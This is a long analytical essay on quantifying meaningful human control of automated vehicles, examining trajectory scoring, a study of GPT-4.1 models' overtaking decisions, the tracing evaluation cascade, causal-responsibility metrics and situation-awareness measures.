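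The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when someone has no weight. With a weight of 0.56 for the policymaker, it is about 0.48. This lowers the final score for overtaking from 0.80 to 0.38, even though the car drives exactly as before and satisfies each person just as well. Final scores calculated with different weights are therefore not comparable, and a low score may reflect the evaluator's priorities more than the car's behaviour.

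The factor also can't do what its designers want, because for any given weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and so never changes which trajectory ranks first. Someone with a weight of 0.01 would still have almost no influence on the car's choice, and the factor would only shrink every score. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants strict compliance with the law may have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. But adjusting it would not change the choice as long as the factor depends only on the weights and stays above zero.

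Another team would also have trouble reproducing the numbers. The paper and the thesis both report a balance factor of 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the formula printed in both gives 0.404. Leaving out one of the formula's divisions gives 0.487, so the software probably does that.

Interviews could help set better weights. For the thesis, Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles and sorted the reasons they gave into thirteen categories, including safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with rules. The experts consistently put safety first. They treated compliance as a conditional obligation, which could give way when it conflicted with other goals. These priorities are only those of experts, and cyclists might answer differently.

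The experts' priorities also don't translate directly into weights. If safety comes first, no amount of convenience should compensate for a serious danger, but in a weighted sum a large enough gain for the driver can outweigh any loss for the cyclist. A closer translation would discard unsafe trajectories first and then compare the rest. According to the thesis, nobody has yet built these priorities into a scoring framework of this kind or validated the result.

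### Changing the reasons

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Researchers have begun to use such models to recommend and explain driving actions. A fluent explanation does not show that the stated reasons influenced the decision, because the model may have produced them afterwards. These models also have no separate planning step at which an evaluator could score candidate trajectories. The CARE-Drive team therefore changed the information they gave the models and recorded whether the models' decisions changed.

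The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. They excluded OpenAI's newer models because of cost and access, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. Each model received a dashboard image from a driving simulator and a description of speeds, distances and traffic. The car had been behind a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with double solid lines, and the opposite lane was empty. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In earlier research, most experts had recommended overtaking in this situation.

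In one condition, the prompt gave the model only its role as a decision-making component of an automated vehicle. In the other, it also included all thirteen categories of reasons from the expert interviews and an instruction to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. Some prompts also included an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought) or to compare the benefits and risks of both options (tree of thought). The team ran each combination 30 times.

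Without the reasons, no model ever overtook, whichever way the prompt asked it to think. With them, the number of overtakes in 30 runs was as follows:

| Prompt with reasons | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further instruction | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Adding the reasons clearly changed what the two larger models did. But this stage rewarded agreement with the experts in a single scene, and a model that always overtook after reading the thirteen reasons would have achieved a perfect 30. The team then took GPT-4.1, the only model with perfect results, and tried it in two further scenes, one with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision and one with a car waiting behind. They also varied whether the model could explain itself at any length or only in a few sentences. The tree-of-thought prompt,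 which they later selected, led to these numbers of overtakes in 30 runs:

| Scene | Explanation of any length | A few sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other traffic | 23 | 29 |
| Oncoming car | 28 | 0 |
| Car behind | 12 | 1 |

When its answers had no length limit, the model overtook slightly more often with an oncoming car than without one, although the difference could be due to chance. Suryana and colleagues describe the 28 overtakes as strong alignment with expert judgement, but the experts had recommended overtaking when the opposite lane was empty. When its answers had to be short, the model never overtook with a car oncoming, as one would want from a careful driver. However, the team chose the tree-of-thought prompt largely for its high rate of overtaking with long answers.

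The last stage comes closest to testing the tracking condition. The team kept the oncoming-car scene and the prompt with all thirteen reasons, but varied the facts that make those reasons stronger or weaker. They used five values for time to collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and three for following time. They also varied whether there was a car behind and whether there was a passenger in a hurry. With both lengths of explanation, this made 120 combinations, and they ran each one 30 times. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of overtaking when the others stay the same.

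Increasing the time to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds raised the estimated probability of overtaking from 12% to 74%, a large and sensible effect. A car behind raised it from 12% to 35%, and a hurried passenger lowered it to about 6%. How long the car had been following the cyclist made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the trajectory score, in which following time can reduce the values of both the driver and the cyclist almost to nothing.

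Whether these are the right responses is partly a moral question. The team had expected a hurried passenger to make overtaking more likely, but one could reasonably hold that being late is no reason to cross a double line towards an oncoming car. It is harder to see why being late should count against overtaking. A car behind also had a puzzling effect. It made overtaking more likely when there was an oncoming car, but on an otherwise empty road it cut the number of overtakes from 23 to 12. This is hard to reconcile with the intelligible pattern of responses that Fischer and Ravizza require.

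In CARE-Drive, the requested length of the explanation affected the model's decision to overtake a cyclist even more than the time to collision did. Asking for a few sentences cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 65, whereas varying the time to collision across its full range raised them by a factor of about 20. Tracking requires ignoring irrelevant factors as well as responding to relevant ones, and the model failed to do this because explanation length has no bearing on whether to overtake. A test of tracking therefore needs to include both relevant and irrelevant changes.

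The experiment also can't show which of the stated reasons mattered, or whether their content did, because the team always added all thirteen together and never removed or reversed one. The added text includes an instruction to weigh legality against other considerations, which may simply work as permission to break the rule. The last stage used only prompts that contained the reasons, so it can't show whether the model would have responded to time to collision without them. In the abstract, the team describes the framework as assessing whether human reasons "causally influence" decisions, but in the discussion they claim only systematic associations.

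A stricter test would change one stated reason and keep the rest of the prompt the same. For example, the prompt could include a rule that the car may cross a double line only to prevent injury. If the model still overtook a healthy cyclist on an empty road, it would not be responding to the legal rule in the prompt.

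## The evaluation cascade for tracing

Researchers can test tracking by changing the facts and watching what the car does. Tracing has to be measured differently, because it concerns whether someone understands the system and knows they will have to answer for it. In 2019, Simeon Calvert and other researchers at Delft devised the evaluation cascade, a table that scores four aspects of tracing in order and carries the lowest score forward. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it as a way to quantify an otherwise purely qualitative assessment, mainly for policymakers and engineers.

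The cascade scores the people along a chain of control, and it belongs to a wider attempt to follow control through all the parts of an automated car. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) breaks automated driving down into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that manufacturers, software developers and licensing authorities can identify that chain.

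### Four aspects and one rule

The four aspects are operation, involvement, understanding and moral awareness. Operation is whether someone or something is driving the vehicle, and involvement is whether a human has a part in it. Both are preconditions for human control. Understanding is how well a person understands the system and can use it, and moral awareness is how well she understands her moral responsibility for it. The last two correspond to the two parts of the tracing condition.

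A rater scores each potential agent on each aspect using a six-point scale, which seems to run from 0 to 5 because the published scores are out of 5. For each aspect, the rater takes the highest score any agent received, compares it with the score carried down from the previous aspect, and keeps the lower of the two, called the critical score. The critical score for moral awareness, the last aspect, is the tracing score of the whole system.

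The order of the aspects affects the critical scores along the way but not the final result. If M is the highest score for an aspect, then

tracing score = min(M for operation, M for involvement, M for understanding, M for moral awareness)

and a minimum is the same in any order.

Unlike an average, the rule doesn't require equal steps between the six points, but it compares scores directly, so a 3 for understanding must be as good as a 3 for moral awareness. Suppose a car gets a 3 for understanding, a 2 for moral awareness and higher scores for the rest. Its tracing score is 2, with moral awareness as the weak point. If another team described the levels of moral awareness more generously, so that the same car got a 4, the tracing score would be 3 and the weak point would be understanding.

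### The published case

In the published example, a dual-mode car, Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 out of 5. The rule keeps the lower score at each step, so the result falls from 5 to 4 and then to 2, which is the tracing score. They conclude that it is fairly easy to establish whether anyone has operational control, and who, but that designers have trouble building meaningful human control into the car.

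They call the first two numbers critical scores. If the other two are also critical scores, one can work backwards to the highest rating that each aspect must have received:

| Aspect | Published score | Highest rating that any agent received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding | 2 | 2 |
| Moral awareness | 2 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

We could then learn very little about moral awareness from the last 2. A driver who fully accepted her responsibility would also get a 2, because no later score can be higher than the 2 for understanding. Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat both understanding and moral awareness as weak, which is justified only if moral awareness was itself rated 2.

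Experts on meaningful human control have noticed that the cascade loses information. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked five experts about using the cascade for a robot that searches burning buildings under human supervision. All five wanted to see the individual scores as well as the final one. The paper illustrates why with two operators. An overloaded operator has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2, so the inexperienced operator has the higher tracing score. But the full ratings might show that the overloaded operator lacks only the ability to interact with the robot, which the designers could perhaps fix by having it send fewer messages. The inexperienced operator might be weak at understanding the robot, interacting with it and recognising her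 responsibility.

It is also unclear whom the published scores describe. Santoni de Sio and colleagues attribute the 5 and the 4 to the automated driving control system, meaning the car's software and sensors. The two 2s concern "a person's" understanding and awareness, but their discussion of the case doesn't say who that person is or who assigned the scores. According to Verhagen and colleagues, the original team presumed an inattentive driver who struggles to take back control. The scores therefore seem to describe an assumed situation rather than any driver's test results.

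A low score for understanding is still plausible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also describe a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars. This supports a low score, but it can't show that a 2 is more accurate than a 1 or a 3.

Giving the automated system a score conflicts with the stated rule, which takes the highest score among human agents, but following the rule literally would cause a worse problem. If the inattentive driver got a 1 for operation and the machine didn't count, the tracing score could not exceed 1. Every driverless car would fail in the same way, however well its designers understood it and accepted responsibility for it, even though the theory was meant to allow control without direct operation. Verhagen and colleagues avoid this by scoring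 the human and the machine separately for operation and taking the higher score. Almost any moving vehicle guided by a human or a machine will then score well on operation, so this aspect hardly distinguishes one car from another.

Involvement can cause the same problem. An engineer might deserve a 5 for both understanding and moral awareness but be asleep at home while the car drives. A rater who takes involvement to mean participating in the trip might give her a 1, and if nobody else is involved, the car's tracing score is 1. But tracing requires only a suitable person somewhere in the system's design or use, so involvement should record whether such a person exists rather than how active that person is during the drive.

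### The engineer and the driver

The cascade can also give a score that is far too high. In an invented example, a car's engineer knows that its camera loses the lane markings when the sun is low, but thinks the driver is responsible for whatever happens on the road. The driver accepts that she would have to answer for a crash, but believes the car can detect whatever she can see. Operation and involvement both have a critical score of 5.

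| | Engineer | Driver | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Moral awareness | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | |

The cascade takes the engineer's 5 for understanding and the driver's 5 for moral awareness, so the tracing score is a perfect 5, even though nobody who knows about the automation's problem with low sun feels responsible for it. When the sun is low one evening, the driver does not take the wheel because she sees no danger, and the engineer has not restricted the automation to other conditions because she does not consider that her job.

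Reversing the two steps gives a different tracing score. The rater first takes the lower of each person's scores for understanding and moral awareness, and then takes the highest of these. The engineer and the driver both get a 1, so the tracing score is 1. This person-first rule should cover only understanding and moral awareness, because applying it to operation as well would again require the responsible person to be driving.

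With the same ratings, the cascade can never give a lower score than the person-first rule. Suppose the best-placed person's lowest score is 3. She then scores at least 3 for both understanding and moral awareness, so the highest score for each is also at least 3. The cascade's score can be higher only if different people have the highest scores for understanding and moral awareness, which is common where people specialise, as they do in the design and use of cars.

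The theory supports the person-first rule. In the paper that presents the cascade, Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that at least one agent must possess "both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness". They justify taking the highest score by saying that control may already be guaranteed if one agent performs perfectly on an aspect. That is reasonable for a single aspect, since a passenger's ignorance doesn't matter much if the driver understands the car perfectly, but it doesn't justify combining one person's understanding with another's moral awareness.

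Several of the same researchers had also judged tracing person by person in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020), which considered the drivers and designers of three cars that had crashed. They thought a driver should be able to appreciate that she may be held responsible, but doubted that the drivers could properly appreciate what the cars could do or how well they could react themselves. The designers knew their systems' capabilities and limits, but seemed not to fully appreciate that they too could be blamed. Calvert and colleagues concluded that neither group satisfied tracing.

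This almost exactly matches the pattern in the invented example. If a rater gave each group a 4 for its strength and a 1 for its weakness, the cascade would give those cars a 4, as long as operation and involvement scored at least 4. The person-first rule would give them a 1, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion.

### Whether responsibility can be shared

The fact that the engineer and the driver share responsibility only partly supports the cascade's 5. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe different people along the chain, each with their own tasks, but want all of them to be capable of those tasks and well aware of their responsibility. A driver doesn't need to understand the software as its engineer does, and the engineer doesn't need to be good at taking the wheel in an emergency. Dividing the work this way reduces what each person has to know, but the engineer still has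 a 1 for moral awareness. If anything, the passage suggests a stricter rule, under which everyone with a task must do well on both counts.

Whether two people can pool their scores also depends on the kind of responsibility involved. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot understand what a system they belong to is doing or cannot explain it to others. Pooling has some appeal for this gap, since after a crash the engineer could explain what went wrong and the driver could answer to the victim. A gap in active responsibility arises when people are unable to meet their obligations regarding the technology. To meet those obligations, the driver needed the engineer's knowledge before the crash, so an explanation afterwards would not close this gap.

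Pooling is most convincing when the knowledge does arrive in time. An operator might supervise automated shuttles from a control room, with an engineer at the next desk who warns her when the sun is getting low. The operator accepts responsibility for the shuttles and can ask the engineer about anything she doesn't understand. But if access to information is enough, she is then in a position to understand the system herself. A rater could reasonably raise her score for understanding from 1 to 4, and with a 5 for moral awareness, the person-first score would also rise to 4. The person-first score can therefore rise with good cooperation, whereas the cascade score is 5 even if the engineer and the operator have never spoken.

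### What the rater has to decide

Neither rule specifies which agents belong in the table. Adding an agent can never lower the score, because both rules use the best result among the agents. Under the cascade, a new agent can raise the score by being better than the others on only one aspect. A manufacturer could therefore improve a poor score for moral awareness by listing a conscientious safety officer who knows little about the car.

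The published 2 for understanding suggests that the original raters used a short list of agents. Under the rule, a 2 means that no agent scored higher, although Calvert and colleagues said in their analysis of the three crashes that designers do appreciate their systems' capabilities and limits. Perhaps the raters considered only the driver, or thought that designers know too little about how people use the car in practice. If they had included a designer with a 5 for understanding, and the driver's moral awareness was also a 5, the tracing score would have been 4 instead of 2, with no change to the car or the people.

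Calvert and colleagues suggest that authorities with a role in approving a vehicle's design could also be candidates for tracing. But an organisation is harder to rate than a person. The crash analysis infers that designers have a limited sense of their own responsibility from the disclaimers that many companies use to protect themselves. An engineer may feel strongly responsible for a car even if the legal department wrote its disclaimer. Treating the company as a single agent could also hide the problem in the invented example, because one department might supply the understanding and another the moral awareness. Applying the person-first rule would not reveal this, since the whole company would occupy one column of the table.

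Raters also have to choose which moment to score. A driver who understands her car and is paying attention may deserve a 4 at the start of a trip, but after an hour of watching the automation work, she may be too inattentive to take over. She may then deserve a 1, because the cascade counts the ability to use the system as part of understanding it. The published case assumes an inattentive driver, so the same car might score higher with an alert one.

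Even when raters agree on the list and the moment, it isn't obvious what earns a 2 or a 3. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the table a compressed version that users can expand and refine, and they describe the ratings as subjective. They say a controller needs both theoretical knowledge and practical skill. Suppose a driver can explain the car's limits perfectly but reacts slowly when she has to take over. One rater might give her a 3 as a compromise, while another might give her a 1 because her knowledge is useless if she can't act on it. Verhagen and colleagues settle this for their firefighting robot by scoring a person's ability to understand it separately from their ability to interact with it and taking the lower score, so someone with a 5 and a 1 gets a 1.

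Verhagen and colleagues also want to replace some of the raters' impressions with tests. One of their experts suggested asking an operator what the robot will do in a given situation, then letting the robot act and checking the answer. They propose pausing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator about the robot's behaviour and decisions. To measure the ability to interact, they would count how often she intervenes when the robot wrongly assigns a moral decision to itself. These tests would make the score for understanding depend less on a rater's opinion, but someone would still have to convert the results into points. If each point were worth 20 percentage points, an operator who answers 60% of the questions correctly would get a 3. A regulator who considers it dangerous to misunderstand a robot 40% of the time might give her a 1.

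The method also scores only the operator for involvement, understanding and moral awareness. This prevents the cascade from combining different people's strengths, but it means a designer who meets both parts of the tracing condition can't raise the score.

None of the five experts wanted a minimum score that would count as sufficient tracing. They thought designers should aim for the highest score possible, and one objected that a threshold would automate a decision that the cascade should only inform. Having no threshold makes sense when comparing two designs of the same robot. But the theory requires a person with *sufficient* expertise and moral awareness, and an authority deciding whether to approve a car still has to judge whether a score of 2 out of 5 is enough.

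## Measuring the human share in an outcome

Tracing concerns what a person understands and accepts, so she can meet the condition without doing anything while the system runs. Some engineers measure causal responsibility, which sounds similar but is easier to calculate. It is how much a person's actions contributed to an outcome, regardless of what she knew or intended. One measure divides responsibility for decisions between a person and the automation that advises her, and a second is based on how much one road user restricts another.

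### What the automation leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, base the human share on how uncertain the outcome remains once one knows what the automation did. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a result that never varies and one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The formula is

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

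Z is the action that the person and the automation produce together, and Y is everything the automation detected, calculated and recommended. H(Z) is the entropy of the action, and H(Z | Y) is the average entropy that remains when Y is known. The share is 0 if the automation's output determines the action, and 1 if the two are statistically independent. If the person makes the final decision, Z is that decision.

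Suppose a factory inspector has to reject defective items, which make up 40% of the total. Defective items tend to be longer, but the lengths overlap, so by eye she would get 69% of items right. An alarm system also shows her a red light for items it classifies as defective and a green light for the rest. A poor alarm classifies 69% of items correctly, and an accurate one 87%. She loses two points for accepting a defective item, loses one for rejecting a good one, and earns one for every correct decision. The table shows her results if she combines the light with her own judgement as well as possible.

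| | Poor alarm | Accurate alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items she rejects after a red light | 79% | 98% |
| Items she rejects after a green light | 16% | 1% |
| Entropy of her decision, in bits | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Entropy left once the light is known | 0.684 | 0.116 |
| Human share | 69% | 12% |

Her eyesight and authority are the same in both cases. Her share falls because the accurate light is nearly always a better guide than her own impression, so she rarely has reason to overrule it.

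Douer and Meyer apply the same reasoning to a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. If errors are weighted the same way for both, the operator's share in the outcome drops below 20% when the machine distinguishes targets more than twice as well as she does, and is close to zero when it does so more than three times as well. Without time pressure, the result is the same whether she must authorise each attack or can only veto it.

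The formula measures how well one set of decisions predicts another, which is not quite the same as influence. Suppose the inspector covers the light with tape, and she and the alarm are both always right. Her decisions match the light perfectly, so her share is 0, although the light had no effect on her. That score is defensible as a measure of what Douer and Meyer call her *unique* contribution, since the factory would have got the same result without her. But an inspector who decides by tossing a coin gets a share of 100%, because the light doesn't help to predict how the coin lands.

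### What people did and what they thought they did

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran the inspection task as an experiment with 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The items were rectangles on a screen. Their lengths overlapped a lot for half of the students, as in the example above, and less for the other half, who could therefore judge as accurately as the better alarm. Each student judged 100 items with each alarm, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

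The researchers compared three values for the human share. The theoretical share assumes that people use the light perfectly, and the measured share comes from their actual decisions. For the self-judged share, participants rated statements from 1 to 7, such as whether they had relied more on the system than on their own ability. A higher score means that they judged their own contribution to be larger.

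| Participants | Alarm | Theoretical | Measured | Self-judged (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The less accurate participants contributed far more than they should have when they had the accurate alarm. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their 46% share is therefore a sign of error, and treating a higher human share as better control would wrongly rank it above the 12%.

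A second experiment gave 30 students the difficult version of the task and two alarms that were equally good at telling good items from defective ones. One alarm had the same threshold as before. The other had a threshold set to avoid missing defects, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also turned red for 65% of good ones. This raised the theoretical share from 12% to 73%, because a red light was now weaker evidence of a defect. The measured share rose from 43% to 85%, and the self-judged score from 2.3 to 4.2.

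Across the six conditions, the theoretical and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, so the model predicts which conditions lead to a larger human share. But a high correlation doesn't mean the values agree. In two conditions, the model predicted a human share of 12%, while the measured average was above 40%. Little can be inferred about individuals from six averages, and most of the participants were engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback.

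The self-judged scores followed the measured ones closely, with a correlation of 0.94, but the strongest influence on them was how good participants thought the alarm was, not how much they had actually contributed. The statements were also about contribution, which people may distinguish from responsibility. After using the accurate alarm, the less accurate participants rated their own contribution at 2.5 but gave 4.3 to the statement that a human aided by this system "remains responsible for the classification process". Douer and Meyer treat the second score as a rating of another person's responsibility, and find the same pattern as in the self-ratings after normalising both. But normalising removes the difference in level, which might have shown that people can feel responsible for a process to which they add little. The experiment can't settle this because the two ratings differed in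 both wording and the person being rated.

Participants in these experiments also had no other person to observe. Douer and Meyer (2020) were concerned that people who work with a system may see responsibility differently from those who watch. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, they therefore paired participants, with one of each pair as the "actor", and examined how both users and observers assessed responsibility.

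### Taking away another road user's options

The human share is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer say that it cannot establish a person's responsibility for one past event, so an investigator cannot use it to determine who contributed to a particular collision. The calculation also treats the person and the system as unchanging, so it leaves out learning and fatigue unless one repeats it over time.

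Feasible action-space reduction applies to a single moment. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced it for agents in a simple grid world, and *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extended it to continuous movement. Under this metric, a road user who leaves another with fewer safe options is partly responsible for the path the other takes.

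The calculation starts from everyone's position and speed and looks a short time ahead. It divides the accelerations open to the affected person, by strength and direction, into small ranges. A range counts as safe if no acceleration in it leads to a collision, given what everyone else does. The analyst adds up the safe ranges twice, once with the other road user's actual action and once with the action that the norms of the situation would lead one to expect:

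reduction = (safe options if the other acts as expected − safe options given what the other does) / safe options if the other acts as expected

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the result is limited to the range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the other road user has removed every safe option, and a negative value means they have made room.

In one of George and colleagues' examples, two road users travel one behind the other and are expected to keep a constant speed. The rear one accelerates, the front one brakes lightly, and they collide. Accelerating removes half of the front road user's safe options, for example 30 out of 60, so the reduction is 0.5. Braking removes a fifth of the rear road user's safe options, a reduction of 0.2. George and colleagues also calculate the share of its own safe options that each road user keeps, which is 0.8 for the rear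 one and 0.5 for the front one. They conclude that the rear road user has most of the causal responsibility for its own collision, while the two are equally responsible for the front road user's collision.

The measure doesn't depend on how the affected person reacts, so a near miss counts as much as a crash. It also doesn't treat speed as bad in itself. In another example, where two road users' paths cross, one scores 0.1 for slowing down, because it stays in the way for longer, but −0.2 for accelerating out of the way.

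The score depends on what the analyst considers normal. A pedestrian who walks straight at two others scores zero if people are expected to hold their course, but can get a positive score if they are expected to yield. Two analysts with the same position and speed data could therefore reach different scores. George and colleagues say that designing acceptable norms for this purpose remains an open problem.

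The measure fails when two people each do enough to cause the same harm. If two road users accelerate from opposite sides towards someone standing between them, that person has no safe option left. Yet both road users get a score of zero, because if either had behaved as expected, the other would still have hit the person. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses such cases by scoring groups as well as individuals. The 2025 version also treats road users as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars.

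### Causal share against tracing

Douer and Meyer suggest that their score can estimate how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful human control requires that person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. If this premise refers to the person operating the system, it conflicts with the tracing condition. For example, an engineer might know exactly when a driverless shuttle fails, restrict it to safe conditions and accept that she will have to answer for it. She would satisfy tracing, but the human share would be 0% because the software determines every movement during operation. Feasible action-space reduction would leave her out, because it scores only the people and machines present in the scene. Its formula treats both alike, so the shuttle could get a high score for cutting off a pedestrian.

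Conversely, a person can have a large share in an outcome without understanding the system. The inspector who tosses a coin has a share of 100% even if she has no idea what the light means, and if nobody else at the factory understands the system either, tracing fails. A driver who accelerates towards a cyclist because she wrongly believes that her car will brake by itself could remove all of the cyclist's safe options and get the maximum score of 1. George and colleagues deliberately leave out what people know and intend, and describe causal responsibility as only one necessary condition for blame.

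The formula doesn't count the contribution of the shuttle's engineer as human, even though she is also a cause, since she designed it. In the second alarm experiment, the two systems differed only in a threshold that somebody had to choose. This choice raised the inspector's theoretical share from 12% to 73%, but the formula gives no share to the person who made it. Including that person would mean treating the design as another variable, with a probability for every threshold they might have chosen, and nobody knows those probabilities. Feasible action-space reduction has a similar limitation because it ignores everything before its short time window. It would leave out the drunk driver's decision to start drinking, which makes him responsible under tracing.

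Neither measure can therefore replace a tracing score, but both can help to check one. Suppose a company names an operator as the person who understands its system and will answer for it. If her share is close to zero, she may have the duty without the influence, like someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. She could then be blamed for failures she could do little about. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that observers blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. A low share gives the company reason to explain why it named her, but it doesn't prove the choice unfair, because she may have chosen to rely on an excellent system with full knowledge of its limits.

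The gap between the theoretical and measured shares may be more useful for tracing than either share alone. With the accurate alarm, the less accurate students' measured share exceeded the theoretical one by 34 percentage points, which suggests that they misjudged the alarm's ability relative to their own. A rater could use such a gap, instead of an impression, as evidence of how well a person understands a system in practice. But the gap doesn't show exactly what the person has misunderstood. Participants rated the accurate alarm 5.4 out of 7 and the poor one 3.9, so they knew the accurate one was better and still relied on it too little.

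Feasible action-space reduction is most useful for establishing what someone could have done. If other road users had left a driver with no safe option, it would be unfair to blame her for failing to find one, however well she understood her car. George and colleagues also propose running the calculation on large sets of traffic recordings to find high-scoring moments. Experts could then examine what those involved knew and intended, which the recordings alone may not show.

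## Situation awareness, workload and intervention latency as stand-ins for control

Traffic recordings may show that a driver still had a safe option, but not whether she knew about it or had enough time to use it. Psychologists and engineers have studied such questions for decades, mostly with pilots, plant operators and drivers. They measure what a person knows about her surroundings (situation awareness), how much of her mental capacity a task demands (workload), and how long she takes to act when she needs to (intervention latency). These measures are tempting stand-ins for control because the instruments already exist and produce numbers.

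### Situation awareness

Most researchers follow the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. She also devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers analyse a task to work out what a person needs to know to do it. They then run a simulation, freeze it at moments the participant can't predict, hide the display and ask questions. A driver might have to say whether there is a car in the left lane, whether it is gaining on her and whether it will be alongside in three seconds. Her score is the share of answers that match the simulation.

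A total score can hide which kind of awareness a driver lacks. Suppose one driver gets nine out of ten questions about perception right but only three out of ten about the near future, while another gets six right in each group. Both score 60%, but the first driver may see a motorcycle and not expect it to pull out. Endsley therefore recommends analysing the levels or the individual questions separately.

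In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer questions while the task continues and the display stays visible. Researchers record how quickly and accurately they answer, assuming that a well-informed person knows the answer or knows where to look. That seems reasonable for driving, where nobody has to memorise the traffic. But people may also answer slowly because they are busy, and they can put off a question until they have time for it, so the score partly reflects workload.

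Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the sensitivity of the two methods, or how often they detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected. SAGAT did so in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, and SPAM in 64%. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, including some that froze the simulation only once or twice, the figure was 85.5%. SPAM also interfered more with the task. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found any.

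These percentages favour SAGAT, but they were calculated as if the researchers' expectations were correct. If a team wrongly expects a new display to help, a measure that correctly shows no improvement counts as insensitive. Studies that find no difference are also less likely to be published, which makes any measure look more sensitive than it is. Endsley was also assessing a technique she had developed herself.

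Other researchers broadly share her preference. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 systematic reviews of 38 instruments, suggests SAGAT as current best practice but finds little evidence that most of the instruments, including SAGAT, are reliable. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores, or how closely answers to different questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. Low values make a single total harder to interpret, though they are not necessarily a fault, because a person can know about one car and miss another.

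### Whether awareness predicts performance

For control, it matters whether people who know what is going on also act well. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that her method had inflated these figures. She had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Her reason was that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance, but she had used significance itself to decide which correlations were relevant.

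Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of her papers, which reported 241 correlations. Fewer than half were significant. The average correlation was 0.46 after filtering but 0.29 with all the correlations included, and 92% of them were below the filtered average.

Endsley had also given a paper full marks for "predictiveness" if at least one of its correlations was significant. A typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test with 24 people is significant 41% of the time. With three independent tests, at least one is significant about 79% of the time (1 − 0.59³). Most papers would therefore get full marks even though awareness predicted performance only modestly.

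Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and plausible values for individual correlations ran from −0.15 to 0.60. Squaring the average gives 0.07, so awareness accounts for about 7% of the variance in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association with performance as moderate. It also finds that awareness depends more on the type of task than on any other factor it examined, so a driver's score on a motorway may be a poor guide to how she would do at a junction.

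Awareness can still matter despite the weak average correlation. A driver may see a hazard clearly but brake too late, or miss it and escape because the other car swerves. But the weak correlation does mean that a good SAGAT score is limited evidence that the driver could have prevented a crash.

### Eye movements

In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) look for bodily measures that don't interrupt the task, partly because traffic on a real road can't be paused. They test two ways of recording brain activity. Eye tracking is more common. Cameras record where a person looks, for how long and how often, and some production cars already monitor their drivers' gaze.

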